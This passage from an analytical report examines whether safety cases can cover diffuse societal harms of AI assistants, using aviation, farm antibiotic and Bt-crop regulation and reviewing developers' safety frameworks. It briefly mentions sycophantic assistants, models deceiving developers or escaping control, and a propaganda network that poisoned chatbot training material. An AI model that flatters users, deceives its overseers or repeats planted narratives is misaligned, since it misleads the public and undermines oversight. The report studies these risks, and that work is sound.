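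*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which small groups discussed controversial political topics and regrouped between rounds, while some participants saw AI-written suggestions for their messages. It reports that the suggestions can reduce people's tendency to sort themselves by opinion. But how much a participant used the suggestions had almost no correlation with the change in opinion diversity recorded for that participant (−0.05 with one version of the assistant and 0.10 with the other). The researchers take this as a sign that the effect works through the network. A missing correlation in one experiment is weak evidence for this, but if they are right, a provider that compared its heavy and light users would miss the effect.

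Outside the laboratory, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that positions have moved further apart while hostility between the sides has eased. The proposed explanation is that language models favor no side and tend to reinforce the user's view. If so, AI could increase the variance of opinion while leaving fewer distinct positions, as in the example of the seven-point scale.

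Much of the work on how opinions spread uses models or simulations. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a biased AI system rewrites the messages people send one another, and the bias grows as they influence each other. In a much simpler version, each person's opinion, on a 100-point scale, is a weighted average of their original view (weight a) and what others seem to think (weight 1 − a), and an assistant shifts every message by b points. If s is the average original view and x is the average opinion once everyone has settled, then x = as + (1 − a)(x + b), so x − s = b(1 − a)/a. With a = 0.2 and a one-point shift that nobody would notice in a single message, the average opinion ends up four points from where it started. The amplification depends entirely on a, and I chose its value here without evidence.

 

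*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation, without human participants, in which a language model told to be neutral pulled group opinions away from the extremes. The researchers expect that small changes to the prompt would alter such results.

### Institutions

The case that AI weakens institutions rests mostly on theory. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a society might not be safe even if every AI system it used behaved as intended. Many public bodies rely on it taking time and money to write hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings. AI reduces both, so a public consultation could be overwhelmed without anyone submitting an improper document. Großmann takes this example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who argue that individually safe systems can undermine institutions when people use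 them at scale. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, classify risks from groups of AI agents by working through scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. Such scenarios help analysts list hazards but can't show how often those hazards occur.

The closest thing to a measurement inside an institution comes from academic peer review. A detection tool classified as AI-generated 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews written for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, although the conference prohibited such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues studied about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI. The AI reviews scored the papers one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance.

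Both reviews are of the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. But the detector may make mistakes, and reviewers who hand the job to AI may be more lenient even when they write their own reviews. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that the conference chose worse papers, since the ranking would stay the same if every paper gained a point. But only some papers get an AI reviewer, so some authors gain an advantage by luck, and this spillover can hurt authors who never use AI.

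Abdulhai and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI use was associated with three- to fivefold gains in individual scientists' output and citations, but also with a narrower range of topics studied. This is the same pattern that Doshi and Hauser found, but across a whole profession. Neither finding shows an institution becoming unable to do its job, as the newspaper did.

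### Could small effects accumulate?

Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments concentrate on catastrophes and identifiable incidents, and so neglect harms that build up through everyday use. They start from social media, where what people see influences what they choose next, and think four features of AI assistants could strengthen this loop. An assistant writes new material in response to a user's latest objection, while a feed mostly selects from existing posts. It can infer worries and goals from what the user says. If it has a memory, it can carry those inferences into later conversations. Because people use the same assistant for work, relationships and shopping, an inference from one part of life can affect advice about another.

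They present the tightening as a hypothesis and don't assume that repeated use is harmful. Repetition also helps people learn, and they cite research in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. Anyone claiming harm must specify a bad outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. The longer experiments they describe had mixed results. In one, using a sycophantic assistant, which agrees with users too readily, for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another, four-week experiment, the randomly assigned types of chatbot use had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their problems may have led them to use it more.

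Li and colleagues are right that a clean sample of outputs does not show that sustained use is safe, but their worked example concerns one person and one assistant. If researchers confirmed it, they would have shown a harm to individuals that could be added up across users. For opinion to homogenize, many people's conversations would also have to push them the same way.

### From samples to populations

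An effect found in an experiment may be hard to detect in a population where only some people use AI. Two texts are most alike when both writers had help, but if a share u of writers use an assistant, both writers use one in only u² of pairs. Agarwal and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.48 between texts by two unaided writers and 0.54 between texts by two aided ones. If a mixed pair scores 0.50, the population average rises by 0.009, to 0.489, when a fifth of people use AI. It rises by 0.025 when half use it and by 0.06 when everyone does. Early monitoring could therefore find almost no change even if a much larger one follows as more people use AI.

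Abdulhai and colleagues cite evidence that people are starting to use the language patterns of AI models in speech, which suggests that AI affects people's style even when they are not using it. The evidence that texts are converging is fairly good, although the size of the effect depends on the baseline and the measure. Experiments show that AI can change individuals' opinions, mostly over short periods. Across populations, there are signs of change in language, peer review and the choice of research topics. None of these studies shows that AI has reduced the variety of opinion in a town or a country, or left a public institution unable to function.

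To show that AI homogenizes opinion, researchers would have to ask a representative sample the same open question repeatedly, sort the answers by position, and record which assistants people use. They would also need answers that AI did not write, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not reliably get for even three questions.

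## Have other industries argued safety for harms that no single product causes?

A mid-air collision involves two aircraft, often from different airlines. Drug-resistant bacteria emerge from the combined use of many medicines, and crop pests evolve in response to everything that farmers in a region plant. Regulators have had to decide what counts as safe in all three cases, so these cases are a test of the critics' claim that nobody can argue safety for a harm with many causes. Only the aviation example is a safety case in the strict sense. With drugs and crops, a regulator assesses one company's product or attaches conditions to it, which is closer to an AI provider's position.

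### One safety case for a whole airspace

In January 2002, 41 European states cut the minimum vertical gap between aircraft cruising at 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The change, called reduced vertical separation minima (RVSM), opened six extra flight levels. In *Ten years of RVSM* (2012), the programme's manager, Joe Sultana, put the capacity gain at up to 25 per cent.

The danger comes from the combination of aircraft in the airspace, not from any one of them. Suppose two aircraft's altimeters show them 1,000 feet apart, but the lower one is 500 feet higher than its altimeter shows and the upper one is 500 feet lower. They are then at the same height, although either error alone would have left 500 feet between them.

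EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, therefore made one argument covering all operators. It used limits set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. Vertical collisions should cause no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, with faults in height-keeping equipment accounting for no more than 2.5 of those. EUROCONTROL's safety objectives also required that RVSM not increase the overall risk of collision between cruising aircraft.

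Counting accidents could not show that the airspace met such a low limit. A critique titled *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* uses EUROCONTROL's figure of 8 million flights a year and assumes two hours per flight, which gives 16 million flight hours a year. At that rate, an airspace at the overall limit would have a fatal accident about once every 12.5 years. The critique estimates that EUROCONTROL would need 10 to 20 years of data for reasonable confidence.

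EUROCONTROL instead measured errors in height, which every flight produces. Ground stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland picked up radar transmissions from passing aircraft at several points, calculated each aircraft's true height, and compared it with the height the aircraft was reporting (Parry, 2002, *RVSM in Europe*). A collision risk model then combined how often aircraft pass directly above one another with how likely their height errors are to use up the gap between them. Sultana's team linked the model to an analysis of other hazards, such as mistakes by controllers.

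Each approved aircraft needed two independent systems for measuring altitude, an autopilot that could hold altitude to within 65 feet, an altitude alert, and a transponder. Controllers kept aircraft without approval, mostly government ones, 2,000 feet from other traffic. No airline had to calculate its share of the collision risk. EUROCONTROL avoided apportionment, the division of a harm among its causes, by turning a collision-risk limit for the whole airspace into one equipment standard for all approved aircraft.

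EUROCONTROL's governing council approved the change with less evidence than planned. The team had meant to monitor 90 per cent of flights, counted by combinations of operator and aircraft type. Sultana admitted to Parry that the council decided before the team had monitored enough aircraft, although the team filled some gaps by carrying portable GPS units on board.

Later monitoring supported the claim about equipment much better than the claim about overall risk. In *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, Izquierdo estimated the risk from equipment at 0.03 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, about 85 times below its limit. The overall risk was between 0.81 and 1.97 per billion, also within the limit, so equipment contributed less than 4 per cent of it. Nearly all the rest came from operational errors, such as mistakes by pilots or controllers. EUROCONTROL relied on member states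 to report these errors, and some under-reported them. The upper estimate of overall risk had more than tripled in a year, partly because more states had taken part. Izquierdo called the airspace "tolerably safe" but warned that the gaps in reporting ruled out full confidence.

The safety case may also have had a logical flaw. Most of the aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. EUROCONTROL left this system out of its calculation because it assumed that the system could only reduce risk, which would make the estimate cautious. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, objected that the system sometimes increases risk, and cited an incident over Switzerland in 2000 and the collision near Lake Constance in 2002. If he is right, EUROCONTROL should have multiplied the risk in each type of situation by how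 often it occurs and added up the results. Ladkin claimed only that the safety case had not shown the airspace to be safe with the equipment that aircraft actually carried, not that the airspace was unsafe.

An AI provider could make the same mistake if it assumed that competition only adds variety and left its rivals out of its safety case. In the town with the empty site, that assumption would be wrong if all the assistants favoured the same five ideas.

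The method can give results its sponsors do not want. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR assessed the same change for Africa and the Indian Ocean in its *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*. It found that the equipment met its limit but that the total risk was three times too high. A safety case for jointly caused harm can therefore fail, which is a good sign that the argument has content.

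### What one drug adds to resistance

Antibiotics given to farm animals can favour resistant bacteria, which may then reach people in meat. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" to human health before it approves such a drug for food-producing animals. Its Guidance 152, *Evaluating the Safety of Antimicrobial New Animal Drugs* (2026), replaces a version from 2003 and recommends how the drug's sponsor, usually its manufacturer, can assess the risk.

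The sponsor begins with "release", the probability that the proposed use will produce or select for resistant bacteria in the animal between the first dose and slaughter. It gives a low, medium or high rating to factors such as how readily bacteria pass resistance genes to one another and how much of the drug reaches the gut. If the sponsor lacks the data to judge a factor, it should assume the worst and rate that factor high.

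"Exposure" is the probability that people will encounter the bacteria in food. It combines how much of a type of meat people eat with how often that meat is contaminated, so it doesn't depend on the drug. "Consequence" depends on how much doctors need the drug or related drugs. FDA calls a drug class critically important if it is the only treatment, or one of few, for serious bacterial infections.

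Suppose a company wants to sell a drug that farmers would add to the feed of whole flocks of chickens for ten days. The drug's class is rated "highly important," one step below "critically important." Resistance emerges easily, so the release rating is high. Americans eat a lot of chicken, and FDA's illustrative tables rate salmonella contamination of raw chicken as medium, so the exposure rating is also high. Under FDA's scheme, these three ratings give a high overall risk. With a medium release rating, the overall risk would be medium. If the drug were critically important, the initial estimate would be high whatever the other ratings were.

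A high rating doesn't necessarily lead to refusal. FDA might require a prescription, monitor resistance after approval, and limit the drug's use. For a ten-day course, that limit could mean treating individual animals instead of flocks. FDA can also refuse approval if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.

The method is useful for AI because the sponsor only has to assess whether its drug adds to resistance by a known route. It doesn't have to predict how much resistance the country will have or what share the drug will cause. FDA also assessed the harm with ratings instead of probabilities, because it is hard to measure how much effectiveness a drug has lost.

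A provider could copy the three steps. Release would be how strongly its assistants steer different people towards the same answers. Exposure would be how many people use the assistants and accept their suggestions. Consequence would be how much the topic matters, so advice on an election would rank above a motto for a self-help page. The rule about missing data would be hard on providers, because they know little about how often suggestions change what people think.

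Judging one product at a time can miss growth in total use, though. FDA normally asks for no new microbial assessment when another company applies to sell a generic copy, so use could rise without anyone reconsidering the risk. The main assessment also covers only bacteria in food and leaves other routes, such as direct contact with animals, for FDA to consider when it sets conditions. Food Safety Magazine reports estimates of 448,400 drug-resistant campylobacter infections and 212,500 drug-resistant salmonella infections in the United States in 2019. Approving each drug carefully did not make the combined harm small, but these figures don't prove that the method failed. They don't separate the effect of farm drugs from other causes, and nobody knows how many infections there would have been without the method.

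### Refuges in the cornfields

Bt crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. Insects that survive are more likely to be resistant and can pass the resistance on. If resistance spreads, the crops stop working for every farmer in the area, including those who followed the rules, and for every company that sells seed with the same protein.

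The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore requires a plan to manage insect resistance for each Bt crop it registers. According to EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, the aim is to delay resistance as long as possible, since preventing it may be impossible. The main tool is a refuge, an area of ordinary crops where insects without resistance can survive.

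To see why this works, suppose that one insect in a million has two copies of a resistance gene and can survive on Bt corn, and farmers plant a fifth of their corn as refuge. Of 10 million insects, 8 million hatch on Bt corn, and about eight survive. The other 2 million hatch in the refuge, where the toxin doesn't reach them. The eight survivors will almost certainly mate with insects from the refuge, so their offspring will usually have only one copy of the gene, and a high enough dose of the toxin will kill them. Without a refuge, there would be about ten survivors, they could mate only with one another, and all their offspring would be resistant.

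EPA bases the size of the refuge on the risk of resistance. Farmers growing corn with a single toxin against moth larvae have to plant a 20 per cent refuge in the Corn Belt and 50 per cent in cotton-growing regions, where the same pest feeds on both crops. The refuge must be within half a mile of the Bt field so that the insects can meet. Corn with two or more toxins against the same pest needs a refuge of only 5 per cent in the Corn Belt and 20 per cent in cotton-growing regions. In the south-eastern states, EPA lets cotton growers rely on wild plants and other crops as a natural refuge.

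The seed companies do most of the monitoring. Each year they sample and test insects, investigate reports of unexpected damage, and report to EPA. If they find resistance, they must try to contain it, for example by using other insecticides and restricting the affected crop in the area. The companies also survey farmers and inspect farms to check that refuges exist. Farmers who break the rules get a warning, and those who break them two years in a row can lose access to that company's Bt seed.

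Many farmers did not fully comply with the refuge requirements. Goldberger, Merrill and Hurley put compliance in Minnesota and Wisconsin at 72 to 76 per cent in *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance with Insect Resistance Management Requirements* (2005). Farm Progress (2011) reported that, from the 2011 growing season, independent inspectors would carry out the farm checks and concentrate on the highest-risk areas and on farmers who had bought too little refuge seed. For some types of corn, companies can now mix ordinary seed into the bag, so that farmers plant a refuge automatically.

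EPA judges that refuges have largely succeeded in delaying resistance. For the corn rootworm, a beetle, it has had to adopt a separate framework that adds new ways of monitoring and containing resistance and phases out corn that relies on a single toxin against the pest. Bourguet, Desquilbet and Lemarié describe EPA's plan for another pest, the European corn borer, as the most impressive mandatory system of its kind, although they found two of its components not entirely satisfactory.

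The town could set up a refuge too, by collecting proposals for the empty site on paper at a meeting before anyone consulted an assistant. This would keep some unaided ideas in circulation and give researchers of homogenization the human baseline they struggle to obtain. But it is unclear how large the refuge would have to be. The cornfield refuge works because susceptible insects vastly outnumber resistant ones and mate with them, whereas residents could hear an unaided proposal and still prefer the assistant's more polished one.

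A provider could do the equivalent of mixing the seed in the bag by building variety into the assistant, for instance by having it suggest different ideas to different residents. This would not rely on users, but when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests, the gain in variety was small and uncertain.

### What made these arguments possible

The airspace case strongly met all four conditions below. The drug and crop rules worked despite meeting some of them only weakly.

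| Condition | Airspace | Farm antibiotics | Bt crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measure | Height error in feet | Resistance in sampled bacteria | Sampled insects' susceptibility to the toxin |
| Agreed limit | Five fatal accidents per billion flight hours | "Reasonable certainty of no harm", with low, medium and high ratings | Minimum refuge size, with no limit on resistance itself |
| Body that saw the whole | EUROCONTROL | FDA, with help from national monitoring | EPA, mostly through company reports |
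| Power to impose conditions | States could withhold approval to fly with the smaller gap | FDA can refuse or restrict a drug | EPA can attach conditions to registration |

Providers can measure how similar their assistants' answers are as routinely as EUROCONTROL measures height errors. But different measures of variety can rank the same texts in opposite orders, a problem that does not arise when measuring height in feet. A more serious problem is that AI has no equivalent of the collision risk model. EUROCONTROL knew how height errors lead to collisions, and the EPA knew how mating dilutes resistance, but nobody can yet calculate how much variety of opinion a population loses when its assistants' answers become, say, 10 per cent more alike.

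For institutions, it is easier to find things to count. An investigator could count the reporters at council meetings or the submissions to a public consultation, and trace the newspaper's decline through its subscriptions and income. But the newspaper matters because it helps residents know enough to hold the council to account, and that is harder to measure.

Even good physical measures need continued checking. *Altimetry System Error* reports that monitoring has shown that an aircraft's altimetry error, which engineers once assumed was constant, can change over time. If the errors of physical instruments drift, a provider should expect the relationship between its outputs and public opinion to drift much more.

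Only the airspace case had a numerical limit on the harm itself. FDA uses broad ratings, and EPA sets the size of a refuge without saying how much resistance is acceptable. A regulator could likewise limit something that contributes to homogenized opinion, so the lack of an agreed number for that harm is less damaging than the critics suggest.

All three regulators, however, knew which direction was better. People agree on the better direction for some institutions too, since hardly anyone wants a consultation to receive more submissions than officials can read. Homogenization of opinion is different, because people may welcome growing agreement on one question and fear it on another. A limit on it would have to specify the questions it covered, and that choice would be contentious.

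EUROCONTROL monitors aircraft across operators, and its ground stations can measure an aircraft's altimetry error without the operator's help. ICAO's *ASE Case Studies Highlighting the Importance of Compliance with the LTHM Requirement* (2025) describes a station that happened to detect a 500-foot error in a business jet after a modification to the airframe that nobody had assessed. EUROCONTROL relied on states' reports to learn of mistakes by pilots and controllers, which were much harder to track.

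A public survey independent of the providers would be the nearest thing to a ground station for opinion. It could detect a narrowing of views that no provider had reported, but linking the change to assistants would require data on which ones people use. Some institutions can already see the whole of their own problem. Conference organisers, for example, receive every review and can check them all for signs of AI. The newspaper, by contrast, can see its own subscriptions fall but not how residents use assistants instead.

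Aviation authorities, the FDA and the EPA could all set conditions before a product or an aircraft entered service. A comparable power over opinion would be dangerous, because a government that could monitor how varied its citizens' views were, and restrict the tools that shaped them, would threaten the variety it was meant to protect. Anyone proposing such a regulator would have to explain how to keep it independent, a question that the regulators of altimeters and corn did not face in this form.

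Institutions can often impose conditions themselves, without anyone regulating opinion. A council can decide how to take submissions, and a conference can decide who may write its reviews, but these rules still need enforcement. The EPA backed its refuge rule with surveys, farm visits and the threat of losing access to seed, yet about a quarter of the farmers that Goldberger and colleagues studied didn't comply.

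## What have AI developers and researchers written about societal harm so far?

Regulators set the conditions that airlines, drug companies and seed companies had to meet, but AI developers have mostly written their own. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test their models for and the steps they will take if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of the dangers are weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The closest listed danger to homogenized opinion or weakened institutions is persuasion, which some companies now call "harmful manipulation".

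### Persuasion in three OpenAI documents

OpenAI graded persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and brought it back in 2026 with much less detail.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from low to critical and promised to release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. The persuasion grade depended on how good a human persuader the model could replace at almost no cost. A low-graded model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium one matched a typical newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a random stranger. A high-graded one rivalled "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, and a critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

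A tester could apply this scale before release by comparing how far people's views move after reading the model's text with how far they move after reading a person's. But the scale rates one article or one conversation at a time. In the simplified model of opinion described earlier, an assistant that shifted every message by one point out of 100 eventually moved the average opinion by four points, and OpenAI would probably have graded such an assistant low. The scale would also have missed the town's loss of 35 of its 40 ideas for an empty site, because the assistant there wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.

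Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

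The local newspaper that loses its readers to an assistant shows how slow harm can fall short of these criteria. Its closure might count as irremediable, but newspapers were already closing in 2021, and the loss of even several hundred would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The change divided safety researchers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an anonymous researcher who defended it, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society would have to respond to persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI. He also pointed out that the company had left persuasion off its new list of "Research Categories", which covers risks it was not yet ready to track. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger,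 because OpenAI created that list partly for risks that needed more research before anyone could measure them rigorously. The difficulty of testing persuasion was therefore a reason to include it.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reintroduced persuasion under the name harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote the document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

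OpenAI now defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because the risk area is new, although it graded persuasion on four levels in 2023. It has set tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too.

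OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It then documents why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, much like a safety case that lists its defeaters. But OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, so there is no level against which anyone could judge the evidence.

OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better for these risks than testing beforehand. This is sensible, but the company mostly monitors its own products for signs of misuse. In the town example, an investigator looking for a coordinated campaign would find no misuse, only 1,000 residents asking honest questions about an empty site.

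A defined threshold can trigger a response, as OpenAI's handling of cyber capability shows. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical level for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused two weeks of training and was holding back much of its work on Astra until it met a tougher security standard. No finding about manipulation could trigger a similar response under the May document, because OpenAI hasn't said what finding would be serious enough.

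### Slow harm and the single incident

OpenAI's 2026 definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These figures are examples, so the definition could also cover other kinds of harm. But they are the definition's only guidance on how severe the harm must be, and both apply to harm from a single event.

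The invented assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines to 100 people a week. If one in 50 of them died, the advice would kill about 104 people a year, twice the number in OpenAI's example, and each death could be a separate incident. The flaw in the assistant could arguably count as a single incident, but the definition is unclear on this.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) reports the same gap in the law. SB 53's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and the paper found no rule in it for adding incidents together. By contrast, rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial firms to group related computer incidents with the same root cause. Under a rule like that, the 104 deaths would count together.

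Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, including one that groups related incidents, and tried them on ten cases. In one case, thousands of uncoordinated users used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In another, OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07 per cent, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Each image or conversation fell below the threshold for escalation, and the criteria flagged the two cases only because the assessors grouped the incidents within each.

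The grouped cases still fitted the severity scale badly. An incident had to reach level 4 out of 5, but neither case did so in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. The scale had no good description of distress or lost dignity, and no way to combine moderate scores from several categories, so the decision to escalate must have rested partly on judgement. Ten cases are also too few to show how well the criteria would work elsewhere.

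Grouping incidents addresses aggregate harm, but it doesn't help with the town or the newspaper, where there are no incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues come closer to covering such cases with "standing conditions", which are continuing, low-severity harms across a large population that have no clear beginning or end. Their example is the gradual erosion of reliable information. An ordinary reporting rule handles these harms badly because it would be triggered either constantly or never.

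Gomez and colleagues borrow their alternative from finance. A bank tracks its fraud losses against a baseline and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance, rather than reporting every fraud as an emergency. For AI, they propose that developers agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set tolerances that trigger a report when a harm becomes unusually common. At present, developers don't count the same harms. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with what OpenAI counted but isn't identical to it. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025.

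A tolerance also depends heavily on its baseline. Developers who began measuring now would treat existing harm as normal, and updating the baseline every year would bring back the "boiling frog" problem, in which harm grows too gradually to exceed the tolerance in any one year.

Even good monitoring by developers would miss some manipulation. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda in material that AI systems learn from. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33 per cent of the time. The people who received these answers had not misused the chatbots, so a search for abusive accounts would not have found them. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered Russia's influence operations, and Gomez and colleagues think that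 even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern.

### Why companies leave some risks out

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that other companies' frameworks had never included it. Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025 dealt almost exclusively with misuse, especially for weapons, and with models that deceive their developers. Persuasion did not meet OpenAI's five criteria, which OpenAI had based partly on Meta's framework.

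*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026), a preprint, compares the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard found that the companies described harmful manipulation fluently where the law required them to, but that most of their voluntary frameworks left it out. He calls the gap between a company's own list of risks and the regulators' list the "safety differential", and a neglected risk an "orphan risk". He rewrote the paper from a draft he had produced with a model from Anthropic, one of the companies he compares.

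Maynard names four filters that determine which risks companies keep in their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI's record supports some of these filters better than others.

Difficulty of measurement does not fully explain why OpenAI kept nuclear risks as a Research Category in 2025 but left persuasion out. Researchers can test how persuasive a model is, as they did with GPT-4 in the debate experiment described earlier, and OpenAI had already written a scale for persuasion. Nuclear risks are arguably harder to test for, since OpenAI said that it couldn't fully study them without classified information.

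If auditability means that outsiders can check a company's work, the nuclear example also counts against it as a reason for the change. The change did affect auditability, however. Maynard says that OpenAI's responses to persuasion became discretionary, with no published thresholds, advance commitments or public record of successive versions. He is right about the thresholds but slightly overstates the lack of a public record, because OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec and reports on the misuse it finds.

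Severity best explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and it is the reason the company gave. A nuclear attack would meet a standard based on deaths, whereas a manipulated election might kill nobody. But OpenAI's standard of severity had barely changed. In 2023 it already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals", and it tracked persuasion anyway. In 2025 it applied a similar standard more strictly.

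Competitive cost is the hardest filter to check, because a company has no reason to write down such a motive. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released a model with a high grade for persuasion, and that ban could have become a greater competitive disadvantage as models improved. But the 2025 version allowed the release of high-graded models with sufficient safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list would have been less of a disadvantage than before. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, raised the possibility to Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but the documents don't show whether it was.

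Regulators also use filters, such as SB 53's severity threshold, which is expressed in deaths and dollars. During drafting of the EU code in 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, but the final code does include large-scale manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer following the code might write. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew it mainly from the code but does not endorse it as adequate.

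In METR's template, the developer always assesses manipulation and defines tiers for every risk it assesses, with at least one tier beyond what its models can currently do. OpenAI's document has no such tier. METR also defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of "behaviour or beliefs", whereas OpenAI's core definition mentions only behaviour. METR's wording therefore comes closer to covering homogenized opinion, which is a change in beliefs. But both definitions require the distortion to be strategic, which implies that somebody is pursuing an aim. Neither would cover the narrowing of the town's ideas or the closure of its newspaper, however serious these harms became, because nobody set out to cause them.

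### What the BIG argument claims about society

Researchers who write safety cases have gone further than developers in including societal concerns in their arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from a group at York, proposes an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. Several of the group had also written *Risk of What?*, which assigned systemic harms to "ethical AI" rather than safety. The BIG argument is consistent with this, because it puts an ethics argument at the top, supported by the safety arguments below.

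The layer below the ethics argument covers a whole system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on public roads, and the next layer down covers the AI models inside the system. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues, one capability at a time, that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, much as Goemans and colleagues do for cyberattacks. The developer has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and could include newspaper closures. But if a newspaper closes because an assistant answers questions accurately, it is hard to call that accuracy a dangerous capability.

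The ethics argument comes from PRAISE, a template the York group published in 2024. It uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. A supporting principle, transparency, covers how developers made the system and whether people can understand its outputs. In 2023, Burr and Leslie had proposed another kind of ethics assurance case, built from the bottom up instead of from fixed principles.

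The BIG argument's central claim about society is that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone the system affects. To support it, the developer has to show that the system brings benefits without unjustified harm, that no group bears risks without benefiting, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The developer also has to justify any trade-offs and explain how affected people, or representatives such as regulators, could accept them.

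This would catch some population-level harms. After the newspaper closes, residents who never used an assistant know less about their council and have gained nothing, so the claim that no group bears only the risks would fail. The town with the empty site is a harder case. Every resident gets a better-written proposal and loses the same 35 ideas, so the distribution is equitable even though the town is worse off. The developer would have to address this harm under the claim that the system causes no unjustified harm, which needs a measure of variety and a limit on how much can be lost.

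Habli and colleagues draw the boundary of their BIG argument around an AI system and the people it affects. However, their diagram allows one ethics argument to rest on several system arguments, such as those for an airborne system and a ground-based system that together support navigation. A provider could use the same structure to put all its deployed assistants under a single ethics argument, but it would still have to make assumptions about its rivals, which the BIG argument does not address.

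The evidence is thinner at the higher levels. The requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires include locating a fire to within 200 metres and telling the emergency services within three hours of its start. Developers of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis found that it proposed sudden large changes in drug dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians. Retraining reduced the system's rate to 8 per cent. The main ethical example is a robot that helps people dress at home. Its designers consult the people involved about concerns such as privacy and dignity, then turn the answers into rules for the robot. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into such requirements.

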